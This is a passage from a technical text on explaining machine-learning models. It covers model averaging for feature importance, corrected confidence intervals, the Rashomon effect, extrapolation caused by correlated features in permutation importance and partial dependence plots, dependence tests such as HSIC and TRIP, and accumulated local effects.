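plus noise, so that 15 of the features were useless. They trained neural networks with more than 3,500 weights on bootstrap samples and repeated everything with 100 random seeds. On all three functions, LOCO scores from the averaged network were closer to the reference values and separated relevant from useless features better than averaged scores did. Averaging scores sometimes gave the lower variance, but its larger bias outweighed this. When they replaced LOCO with PFI, the averaged models still predicted much better, yet the importance scores barely improved.

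The researchers also tested this on real measurements of 50 genes from 572 breast cancer patients. Ten genes were known to distinguish the subtypes of the disease, and the researchers shuffled the other 40 across patients to make them uninformative. The averaged model again ranked the ten known genes higher.

Their largest application used data from 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study, to predict body mass index from 2,922 blood proteins. They kept the 50 proteins with the strongest linear associations and trained ten boosted-tree models with different settings. The averaged model explained 62 per cent of the variance, compared with a mean of 54 per cent for the single models. Explaining the averaged model and averaging the single models' importance scores both identified proteins with well-known links to body fat, such as leptin. Only the averaged model gave clearly positive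 importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors. With averaged scores, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero.

This last result is only suggestive, because nobody knows the true importances and the support comes from agreement with what biologists already believed about the two proteins. The settings also varied widely, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some of the ten models were probably poor and made averaging look especially useful. Anyone who computes LOCO should still average the models first. But an auditor of a deployed model has to explain that model, because the average of ten others is a different function.

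### How much of a curve is chance

Explanations usually come without error bars. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, show what this hides with a feature that has no effect at all. Their target is

$$Y = 0 \cdot X_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{10} X_j + \varepsilon,$$

and all ten features are uniform between 0 and 1, so the true partial dependence curve for $X_1$ is flat at 4.5. They trained a random forest on 100 cases and drew its curve, which taken alone could pass for a real effect.

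They then recomputed the curve ten times for the same forest, each time averaging over a different sample of 100 cases. The curves differed because the samples were limited. Even for the true function, the level of such a curve has a standard error of about 0.09. This repetition cannot reveal a bump that the forest has learned by chance, because all ten curves describe the same forest. So they also drew ten new samples and trained a new forest on each. Chance bumps differ from forest to forest and tend to cancel when the curves are averaged, while a real effect would remain.

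In the later paper on the data-generating process, Molnar and colleagues turn such refits into confidence intervals. The analyst splits the data at random into $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test cases, trains the model, computes the PFI on the test cases, and repeats this $m$ times. The estimate is the average of the $m$ scores, with variance

$$\widehat{V} = \Big(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\big(\widehat{PFI}_d - \overline{PFI}\big)^2.$$

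The 95 per cent interval is the average plus or minus $t\sqrt{\widehat V}$, where $t$ is the 97.5 per cent quantile of the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The same method gives an interval at each point of a PDP curve.

Without the term $n_2/n_1$, the formula would give the usual variance of an average, which assumes that each refit uses fresh data. The term is needed because the refits share most of their cases and so resemble each other more than independent models would. Nadeau and Bengio proposed this correction for test errors. With 15 refits, 63.2 per cent of the cases used for training, an average PFI of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 between refits, the uncorrected interval runs from 0.52 to 1.08. It excludes zero, so the feature appears to matter, but the corrected interval runs from −0.06 to 1.66 and includes zero.

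Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on two known functions, using linear models, trees and random forests with 100 or 1,000 cases. The intervals should contain their target value 95 per cent of the time, and the table gives the lowest and highest shares that did.

| Interval for | Way of drawing training data | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | Bootstrap | 38–59% | 86–98% |
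| PDP | Subsampling | 33–51% | 80–95% |
| PFI | Bootstrap | 25–68% | 67–99% |
| PFI | Subsampling | 21–56% | 59–96% |

The corrected intervals are much better but often still too narrow. Adding refits stops helping beyond a point because it adds no data. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits, and the bootstrap for analysts who prefer to be cautious. Lee and colleagues' significance tests on neighbouring features have a similar weakness. They compare scores from 100 bootstraps of the same data, so their p-values are probably too small.

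These intervals are meant to contain the learning algorithm's average result over many datasets, which may differ from the truth. For example, the straight-line model in the three-feature simulation would wrongly give $X_1$ an importance near 0, with a narrow interval. Molnar and colleagues prove that if the algorithm's predictions are right on average, so are its partial dependence curves. For PFI, they prove this only for the conditional version with squared error. They also concede that bias in the predictions is difficult to test for, and that many algorithms are designed to introduce some of it to reduce variance.

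In the heart-disease example, only the slope of the electrocardiogram segment and the type of chest pain had importance intervals that excluded zero after 15 refits. Cholesterol had ranked high in the single forest, but the patient's sex and another electrocardiogram measurement replaced it near the top. The predicted risk still rose with age, but the bump in the curve became smoother, so part of the bump was probably specific to the single forest.

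Because this method averages the scores of separate models, it suits PFI and CFI but would leave the bias in LOCO. Computing an interval for LOCO should involve repeating the whole procedure, including the averaging of models. Fifteen refits of a ten-model average require training 150 models, plus another 150 for each feature tested. This is practical for boosted trees on a small table but hardly so for large networks.

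### Equally accurate models that disagree

Leo Breiman gave the name Rashomon effect to the existence of many different models that predict about equally well, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The models that come close to the best one form the Rashomon set. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, with expected loss $R$ and best member $f^*$, it is

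$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le R(f^*) + \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in loss that the analyst is willing to ignore.

Definitions of the Rashomon set differ on which data decide whether a model belongs to it. *Can we Agree?* (2023) uses the training loss, whereas *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) estimates the expected loss on unseen cases. Unseen cases are the better choice because, judged on training loss, the lookup model that memorised the café's bus numbers would qualify as one of the best, with a training error of 0.

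Models with nearly identical accuracy can disagree widely about which features matter. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports a comparison of ten such models in which the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) compared explanations across several datasets and kinds of model, and found that the results depended on how the models were tuned and how agreement was measured. Noise can make the problem worse, since researchers have proved for specific cases that noisier data tend to admit more models of nearly equal accuracy (*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, 2024).

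Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) to study a feature's importance across the whole class of good models. Their measure, model class reliance, gives the feature's lowest and highest importance among these models. If the lowest value is well above zero, every good model relies on the feature. They also object to explaining an averaged model, because many different averaged models may fit the data equally well, so the choice of which one to explain would still be ambiguous.

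The objection is weaker for averages of the same kind of model, since two averages of a hundred networks each will differ much less than two single networks. It still applies to an averaged forest and an averaged network that predict equally well. Paillard and colleagues equate the Rashomon effect with the optimisation error, which includes differences between random seeds but not between kinds of model. An analyst with two good models of different kinds should explain both and report where they disagree.

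For squared error there is a limit to how far good models can differ. The excess risk is the average squared distance between a model and the true function, so by the triangle inequality two models with an excess risk of at most $e$ satisfy

$$E\big[(\hat f_1(X) - \hat f_2(X))^2\big] \le 4e.$$

As the models approach the lowest possible error, their predictions must converge, but only on the kinds of cases that occur in the data.

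Suppose the café owner hangs up two thermometers that always agree. One model adds 2 sales per degree on the left thermometer, another adds 2 per degree on the right one, and a third, the average of the two, adds 1 per degree on each. All three make the same forecast on every real day. The first model's PFI scores are 800 for the left thermometer and 0 for the right, the second's are 0 and 800, and the averaged model's are 200 each. Averaging the first two models' scores instead gives 400 each. The scores differ because shuffling one thermometer creates days on which the two readings disagree. No such days have occurred, so testing accuracy cannot show which model is right about them.

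## How dependent features force a model to extrapolate, and how to detect it

Two thermometers that always agree are an extreme case of dependent features. Most are related less tightly, like height and weight, so shuffling one feature produces some plausible cases and some that could not exist. Permutation feature importance (PFI) and the partial dependence plot (PDP) both count the model's predictions for all these cases equally.

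### How far a shuffle moves the data

Suppose two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. On a scatter plot, the cases form a narrow cloud along the diagonal. Shuffling $X_1$ moves each point sideways to the $X_1$ value of another random case. The shuffled points form a round cloud that covers the upper left and lower right of the plot, where there were no cases before.

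A rotation of the axes by 45 degrees shows how many points leave the data. Let

$$U = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad V = \frac{X_1 - X_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

In the real data, $U$ and $V$ are independent with variances 1.9 and 0.1. The quantity $U^2/1.9 + V^2/0.1$ therefore has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and it exceeds a value $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. Setting this probability to 0.01 gives $t = 9.21$, so the ellipse

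$$\frac{U^2}{1.9} + \frac{V^2}{0.1} \le 9.21$$

holds 99 per cent of the real cases.

After the shuffle, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $U$ and $V$ both have variance 1. A shuffled point falls outside the ellipse if $V^2 > 0.921 - 0.053\,U^2$. For a point with $U = 0$ this means $|V| > 0.96$, which happens 34 per cent of the time. Averaging over all values of $U$, most easily in polar coordinates, gives

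$$P(\text{outside}) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} 0.01^{1/q(\theta)}\,d\theta \approx 0.35, \qquad q(\theta) = \frac{\cos^2\theta}{1.9} + \frac{\sin^2\theta}{0.1}.$$

About 35 per cent of the shuffled points lie where only 1 per cent of the real cases do. This share rises steeply with the correlation, from 4 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 to 77 per cent at 0.99.

Shuffling can also create points that are impossible, rather than just improbable like these. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from astronomy, where telescopes record faint flashes of light in the atmosphere. Each image's density is defined as the base-10 logarithm of its brightness divided by the product of its width and length. Doubling the width while keeping brightness and length fixed therefore lowers the density by 0.30. Shuffling the widths leaves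 the densities unchanged, so in nearly every shuffled image the density no longer matches the brightness, width and length.

Molnar and colleagues point out that extrapolation can still be the right choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside the data distribution. An example is testing how it reacts to forms with one falsified entry. But extrapolated predictions only add error when the goal is to learn about the real world or about the model's behaviour on real cases.

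### A simulation with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch measured the damage with a target whose true structure is very simple:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and every feature is uniform between 0 and 1. All features are independent except $X_1$ and $X_2$, which the researchers linked with a Gaussian copula by drawing two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 and converting each to its percentile. They generated 2,000 cases, trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, and ranked the features by PFI. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

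For the true function, a feature with coefficient $\beta$ has a PFI of $\beta^2/6$, which is 0.17 for each of the first five features, 0.24 for $X_9$ and 0.38 for $X_{10}$. When all ten features were independent, the three kinds of model reproduced this order, including the five-way tie. With the correlation, the linear regression kept the correct order, but the forest and the neural network ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and frequently above $X_9$. To overtake $X_9$, the PFI of $X_1$ or $X_2$ must rise by 44 per cent relative to it.

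More data helped only partly. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8, so that they should tie with $X_8$ for third to fifth place from the bottom, an average rank of 4. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000 cases. In small samples, any correlation pushed the pair above the features with coefficient 1. As the sample grew, this error disappeared for weak correlations but only shrank for strong ones, where the average rank never fell below 5.

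These errors matter most when analysts use the ranking to discard features. A later version of the paper, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), describes a procedure that repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked feature and retrains the forest. This procedure could keep a group of correlated features that each add little and discard stronger ones.

The result for neural networks is less certain than for forests. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* reports a rerun of the simulation with 50 new datasets and different software. The forest explained 85 per cent of the variance on new data and again inflated the scores of the correlated pair. The neural network explained 99 per cent, and its scores stayed close to those for independent features. A network that has learned a linear function almost perfectly may extrapolate it correctly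 to the corners of the feature space that contain no data, so the original result may partly reflect how those networks were trained.

### Why the linear regression kept the right order

Hooker and Mentch's Theorem 1 explains the exception. For a linear model fitted by least squares, it gives three results:

1. The expected PFI, summed over the training cases, is $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2$, as in the café example.
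2. The partial dependence curve is a straight line, $C_j + \hat\beta_j x$, where $C_j$ is a constant.
3. The curve for a single case, which shows how its prediction changes with feature $j$ while the others stay fixed, is also a line with slope $\hat\beta_j$.

The proof of the first result is short. With $\tilde x_i$ for case $i$ after the shuffle, the change in its squared error is

$$\big(\hat f(x_i) - \hat f(\tilde x_i)\big)^2 + 2\big(y_i - \hat f(x_i)\big)\big(\hat f(x_i) - \hat f(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

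The second term is zero when summed over the cases and averaged over shuffles, because least-squares residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. In the first term, all features except $j$ cancel, which leaves $\hat\beta_j^2(x_{ij} - \tilde x_{ij})^2$. The average squared difference between a value and a random draw from the same column is twice the column's variance, which gives the formula.

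No other feature appears in the result, so correlation between feature $j$ and the other features cannot change the score. The graph of a linear model is a plane with the same slope everywhere. The data along the diagonal determine that slope, and the model also applies it in the empty corners. A forest or a neural network can have one slope among the data and a different one outside them.

Flexibility alone does no harm either, because a model doesn't have to extrapolate when its features are independent. This is why all three models agreed in the first half of the simulation. Large bias therefore requires both dependent features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and colleagues call very common in practice.

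The theorem is less reassuring about linear models than it may seem, because it concerns the fitted coefficient, which correlation makes less certain. With two features and a correlation of 0.9, the coefficient's standard error is 2.3 times as large as with independent features. This did not show in Hooker and Mentch's simulation because it had so little noise and so many cases. If two thermometers always agree, their coefficients are arbitrary, and so are their scores.

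The theorem also doesn't cover regressions with product terms such as $X_1X_2$, although statisticians call these linear models too. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* gives an example using house prices in 506 areas of Boston. A regression with all pairwise products explained 92 per cent of the variance in new cases, more than a forest or a neural network. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the regression's mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the shuffle made the model far worse than a constant forecast. When the researchers restricted the shuffle to values that fitted the other features, the feature's importance fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways ranked highest. In a model like this, large terms with opposite signs can cancel on real cases, and a shuffle breaks the cancellation.

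### What forests predict where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch used two features and the target $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ to show how a forest goes wrong. $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$, but a copula again links it to $X_1$ with a correlation of 0.9. They trained forests on 200 cases and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Where there were data, the predictions depended only on $X_1$, as they should, but in the corners without data they also changed with $X_2$.

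A decision tree divides the plane into rectangles, called leaves. Its prediction for a point $x$ is the average target of the training cases in the same leaf:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1/|L(x)| & \text{if case } i \text{ is in } L(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $L(x)$ is the set of training cases in that leaf. Every leaf must contain some training cases. A leaf that covers the upper left corner, where $X_1$ is low and $X_2$ high, has to stretch to the diagonal to find any. It can stretch downward to cases in which both features are low, or to the right to cases in which both are high.

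If both features are 0.1 and the shuffle changes $X_2$ to 0.9, the right prediction is still 0.1, because $X_2$ has no effect. Suppose seven trees in ten have a leaf that stretches downward and predict about 0.1, while the other three average cases from the opposite end of the data and predict about 0.9. The forest's prediction is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$. Shuffling $X_2$ has increased the error, so PFI assigns importance to $X_2$.

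Trees split on the useless feature, $X_2$, because a forest typically considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and $X_2$ is a good substitute for $X_1$ on real cases. The substitution reduces the forest's accuracy only slightly, so a test on held-out cases would not reveal it.

This explains why a useless feature can look important, but in the ten-feature simulation both correlated features had real and equal effects, and both scores rose. Hooker and Mentch add that when the cases lie along the diagonal, the two features have a stronger joint signal, which attracts more splits. The copula gives the two uniform features an ordinary correlation of 0.89, so when $X_1$ is higher by 1, $X_2$ is higher by 0.89 on average and the target by 1.89. At a tree's first split, $X_1$ therefore looks stronger than $X_{10}$, whose coefficient is 1.5. The correlation also raises the pair's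 share of the explainable variance from 21 to 33 per cent. A tree that splits on $X_1$ also captures part of the effect of $X_2$, and shuffling $X_1$ destroys both.

Correlation can also lower a feature's importance score. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) considers a feature that is closely correlated with three others. Shuffling it hardly reduces the forest's accuracy, because the other three still provide the information, so an important feature may appear unimportant. If the café's model spread the temperature effect evenly over four identical thermometers, each would have an importance of 50, compared with 800 for a single thermometer. A model may therefore still use the information in a correlated feature that has a low score.

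### What neural networks predict there

Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the same two-feature process. The networks' predictions agreed along the diagonal but diverged quickly away from it. Hooker and Mentch suspect that this resembles the way high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the range of their data. The networks' errors had no strong tendency in one direction on average, but any single network could be far off.

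Such random errors still raise PFI, because squared errors cannot cancel. If a network's predictions at shuffled points have extra random error with standard deviation $s$, the expected squared error there grows by $s^2$. If $s$ is 0.5 at the 35 per cent of points outside the ellipse, PFI rises by about 0.09, which is more than half the true score of a feature with coefficient 1 in the simulation.

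Averaging the predictions of many networks, as the previous section recommended for unstable models, should therefore also reduce the part of the error that differs between networks. Averaging many forests helps little, because each forest is already an average of trees. The dependence on $X_2$ in the empty corners remained visible in the average of 100 forests.

A forest is partly protected when it extrapolates because its predictions are averages of training targets and so can't leave their range. Regressions with products and neural networks have no such limit. In the Boston data, extrapolation affected the forest's scores much less than those of the regression with products, the reverse of what one might expect from the simulation. How much dependent features distort an explanation therefore varies with how the model extrapolates, so the analyst should examine both the features and the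 model's output.

### Looking for dependence among the features

A scatter plot of two features is the best first check because it shows the empty regions directly. With 20 features there are 190 plots, which is tedious but possible to inspect. With 200 features there are 19,900, so analysts summarise each pair with a number instead.

The usual number is the Pearson correlation, the covariance of two features divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how well a straight line describes the relation. Independent features have a correlation of zero, but a correlation of zero does not show that features are independent. Suppose $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $X_1$ is symmetric about zero. Then

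$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = E[X_1^3] - E[X_1]\,E[X_1^2] = 0,$$

because positive and negative values cancel in both $E[X_1^3]$ and $E[X_1]$. Yet $X_1$ determines $X_2$ completely. If $X_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, then $X_2$ is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. After a shuffle, only 9 pairs in 25 on average still satisfy the equation. The other 64 per cent are impossible, a larger share than the normal features with a correlation of 0.9 sent outside their ellipse.

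Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted data before computing the correlation. It detects any relation that only rises or only falls, and outliers affect it less than they affect the Pearson correlation. For the values 1 to 5 paired with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the Pearson correlation is 0.76 and the rank correlation is 1. For the parabola, both are zero. For categorical features, Molnar and colleagues list separate measures, such as the phi coefficient and Goodman and Kruskal's lambda. They recommend adding at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence, and suggest the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

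HSIC suits this purpose particularly well because it measures how far the shuffled data are from the real data. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz, 2020) defines it as the squared distance between the joint distribution of the two features and the distribution they would have if each kept its own values but were independent of the other. Shuffling produces this second distribution.

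To measure the distance, HSIC uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-(x - x')^2/\sigma^2)$. With $K_{ij}$ for the similarity of cases $i$ and $j$ on the first feature and $L_{ij}$ for their similarity on the second, the estimate from $n$ cases is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij} + \frac{1}{n^4}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\sum_{i,j}L_{ij} - \frac{2}{n^3}\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_j K_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_j L_{ij}\Big).$$

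The estimate is large when cases that are similar on one feature are also similar on the other. With the simplest kernel, which is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the three terms for the five points of the parabola are 0.2, 0.072 and −0.144. HSIC is therefore 0.128, although both correlations are zero.

The kernel determines which relations HSIC can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if the features are independent. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) explains that with a linear kernel, which multiplies the two values, HSIC tests only for linear relations. It would therefore miss the parabola again.

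An estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero, so the analyst compares it with the values that chance produces:

1. Compute HSIC on the real data.
2. Shuffle one of the features and compute HSIC again.
3. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times and count how many of the results are at least as large as the real one.
4. Add 1 to this count and divide by $B + 1$ to get the p-value.

If none of 999 shuffles gives a result as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.001. Rindt and colleagues prove that the test keeps its false-positive rate and, with enough data, detects any dependence.

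With 10,000 cases, even a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant, although shuffling one of the features would move hardly any points outside the region the data cover. HSIC also has no natural scale because its size depends on the kernel. A small p-value is therefore a reason to look at the scatter plot, which shows whether the dependence is strong enough to matter.

Pairwise checks can miss dependence among three or more features. Suppose two features record coin tosses and a third records whether they differ. Any two of these features are independent, but the three together take only four of the eight possible combinations, and shuffling any one of them makes half the cases impossible on average. Rindt and colleagues also discuss dHSIC, an extension of HSIC that tests several features jointly. Another check is to train a model to predict each feature from all the others. If it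 clearly beats a constant forecast on held-out cases, the feature is dependent on the others.

### Checking the points and the predictions

A PDP can extrapolate even if the features are independent, because many software packages compute it on an equally spaced grid by default. Suppose 99 loan applicants have incomes between 20,000 and 100,000 and one has an income of 2 million. A grid of 20 equally spaced values has steps of about 104,000. One value falls among the 99 applicants, one matches the millionaire, and the other 18 fall in the gap between them, so most of the plotted curve describes incomes that nobody in the data has. Molnar and colleagues recommend using quantiles or randomly sampled values instead. Twenty quantiles, from the lowest income to the highest, would put 19 values among the 99 applicants. This fixes only the spacing, because combining a realistic income with another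 applicant's debts can still produce an unrealistic applicant.

The model's output can show extrapolation too. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* compares the distribution of predictions before and after a shuffle. For the Boston regression, the shuffled predictions had a long, heavy tail that the originals lacked, and restricting the shuffle largely removed it. Computing PFI already produces both sets of predictions, so the comparison takes almost no extra work. But it would miss the typical error of a forest, whose wrong predictions stay within the normal range.

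### A test for forests

Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose a test for that case, the Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation (TRIP). It measures how far a shuffled point is from the training cases a forest uses to predict it, rather than how dependent the features are.

For a point $x$ and a forest of $T$ trees, they compute the average distance from $x$ to the training cases that share a leaf with it:

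$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x_\ell \in L_t(x)} d(x, x_\ell)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|L_t(x)|}.$$

This distance is large in the empty corners, where leaves stretch back to the diagonal. It is never zero, even for ordinary points, so the test needs a standard of comparison. The procedure is:

1. Before training, add a baseline feature of random numbers between 0 and 1, which is independent of everything else.
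2. Train the forest on all features, including the baseline.
3. Shuffle the feature under test and compute $D$ for every test case.
4. Restore that feature, shuffle the baseline instead, and compute $D$ again.
5. Subtract the second distance from the first for each case and average the differences.
6. Swap the two distances at random within each case, average the differences again, and repeat this many times.
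7. Report the share of these random averages that are more extreme than the real one as the p-value.

Shuffling an independent feature leaves the expected distance equal to the baseline. Shuffling a dependent feature moves points away from the data, which increases the expected distance.

Foote and Krizanc first tried this on 500 simulated cases with eight features that contributed equally to the target. They generated the data ten times and shuffled each feature 25 times. The p-values for two correlated features were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each of the six independent features was well above 0.5. The test also worked when the first two features were the sine and cosine of a random angle, which have zero correlation but always lie on a circle.

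Another simulation used two blocks of three features, with a correlation of 0.75 within each block, and two independent features. PFI ranked the independent features lowest, although the true function would give all eight the same score. The test flagged the six correlated features. When the correlation within the second block was only 0.25, the test's p-values for that block were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.75, and PFI hardly inflated the block's scores.

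The p-values are better for comparing features than for controlling errors. If nothing is wrong, a p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but those of the independent features clustered above 0.5. Foote and Krizanc warn against relying on the usual threshold of 0.05. They also judge the inflation by comparing PFI with conditional feature importance, but the two measures can differ even without extrapolation error. If the true function replaces the forest, a feature in a block of three with a correlation of 0.75 still has a PFI of 2 and a conditional importance of about 0.71.

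The test stops working when there are many features. The squared distance between two cases adds up one term per feature, and a shuffle changes only one of them. If the shuffle triples that term, the squared distance grows by 20 per cent with 10 features but by less than 1 per cent with 250. Foote and Krizanc ran simulations with 50 to 150 cases and up to 250 features. The p-values for dependent features rose with the number of features whichever distance measure they used, and adding cases helped only slightly.

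They therefore first combine the features using sparse principal component analysis, which replaces them with a few weighted sums. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, so each sum involves only some of the features. They reduced simulated data with 150 features in six correlated blocks to six components. The median p-values were around 0.7, and PFI agreed closely with conditional importance.

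The real data measured gene activity in prostate cancer, with 12,600 genes but only 102 training and 34 test cases. Foote and Krizanc kept the 630 genes that varied most and summarised them in seven components. Components 2, 4 and 7 had the lowest p-values and the largest gaps between PFI and conditional importance, and they were also more strongly correlated with the other components. For components 3 and 6, the two scores nearly matched. With 34 test cases the p-values could not be decisive, so the result mainly shows which components need a more computationally demanding method. Each component also combines 90 genes on average, so researchers still have no reliable score for any single gene.

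## Effect curves and Shapley values with dependent features

When two features depend on each other, an analyst who draws an effect curve or computes a Shapley value must decide what happens to one feature while the other changes. Marginal methods ignore the other feature and so produce the unrealistic cases described in the previous section, while conditional methods draw replacement values that fit it. For independent features the two kinds of method agree. For dependent features they can disagree even about a model as simple as

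$$\hat f(X) = X_1.$$

Suppose $X_1$ is a patient's weight and $X_2$ is their waist measurement, both rescaled to be standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9. The model uses only the weight.

### Three curves for a feature the model ignores

The partial dependence plot (PDP) for waist is flat because the patients' weights keep their observed values, which average 0, at every point of the curve.

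The conditional counterpart averages the predictions only over patients whose waist is close to the value in question:

$$M_2(x) = E[\hat f(X) \mid X_2 = x] = E[X_1 \mid X_2 = x] = 0.9x.$$

This curve is an M-plot, short for "marginal plot", although it is a conditional method. Apley (2016) notes in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that some software also calls PDPs "marginal plots", so the formula behind any plot with that title is worth checking.

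The M-plot correctly shows that patients with larger waists get higher predictions. But its slope of 0.9 isn't the effect of the waist entry on the model's output, because changing that entry doesn't change the prediction. Apley compares the error to omitted-variable bias in regression, where a feature takes on the effect of a correlated feature left out of the model. If the model were $X_1 + X_2$, both M-plots would have a slope of 1.9, although each feature adds only 1 per unit. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, knows of no scientific recommendation in favour of M-plots.

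Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), also uses only the cases near each feature value, but it averages small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. It then adds these changes up. For a model with derivatives,

$$ALE_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} E\left[\frac{\partial \hat f(X)}{\partial X_j} \,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz - c,$$

where $z_0$ lies just below the smallest observed value and the constant $c$ centres the curve at zero. The derivative of $X_1$ with respect to $X_2$ is zero everywhere, so the ALE curve for the waist is flat, like the PDP. For the weight, all three curves have a slope of 1.

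### Computing an ALE curve

A tree's predictions jump rather than change smoothly, so the estimate uses differences in place of derivatives:

1. Divide the range of feature $j$ into $K$ intervals with about equal numbers of cases. Their borders are $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$.
2. For each case in interval $k$, predict once with the feature at the upper border $z_k$ and once at the lower border $z_{k-1}$, and leave the other features as they were. Subtract the lower prediction from the upper one.
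3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the leftmost interval to the one that contains $x$.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over all cases.

Before the centring in step 5, the curve is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_j^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \Big[\hat f\big(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - \hat f\big(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

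where $n_k$ is the number of cases in interval $k$ and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the influence of the correlated feature. For example, in the model $X_1 + X_2^2$, a case with $X_2 = 0.5$ in the $X_1$ interval from 0.4 to 0.5 has a prediction of 0.75 at the upper end and 0.65 at the lower end. The difference of 0.1 would be the same for any value of $X_2$.

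Apley tested the method on 200 cases scattered closely around the line $X_2 = X_1$, whose target was exactly this function. For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves came close to the true line and parabola. The PDP for $X_1$ was much too high at small values, because the tree overestimated the target in a corner of the feature space with no data. The two M-plots nearly coincided, since each mixed the effects of both features.

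Apley then added noise to the target and trained 50 neural networks on new samples. Their cross-validated share of explained variance was between 0.965 and 0.975, close to the theoretical best of 0.972. The ALE curves were close to the truth for every network, but many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. When features are this dependent, a PDP can therefore be unreliable even if the model's test score is nearly optimal.

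ALE is also faster because it needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP needs one per case for every point on the curve. With 50 points, the PDP needs 25 times as many predictions.

ALE still moves cases away from their observed values, and it moves them further when the intervals are wide. With 1,000 patients and ten intervals, the last interval for weight runs from 1.28 to about 3.2. The algorithm would change a patient's weight from 1.3 to 3.2 without changing the waist, making the patient nearly five standard deviations too heavy for a typical waist. The ends of an ALE curve are therefore the least reliable. Narrower intervals shorten the move but leave fewer cases to average in each interval. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* lists ALE among the methods that suffer from extrapolation, although ALE evaluates the model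 at points much closer to the data than shuffling does.

### When dependent features also interact

The main objection to ALE concerns models in which dependent features interact. For $\hat f(X) = X_1X_2$ and standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the PDP for $X_1$ is flat at $\rho$-independent zero, because the other feature averages 0. The ALE curve is

$$ALE_1(x) = \int \rho z\, dz - c = \frac{\rho}{2}\,(x^2 - 1).$$

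Apley's manuscript omits the factor of one half that the definition requires and Grömping's general formula includes. The curve is a parabola even though the model contains no squared term.

Grömping works through a less extreme case, a linear model with an interaction:

$$f(X) = 200 + X_1 - 0.5X_2 + 0.1X_1X_2.$$

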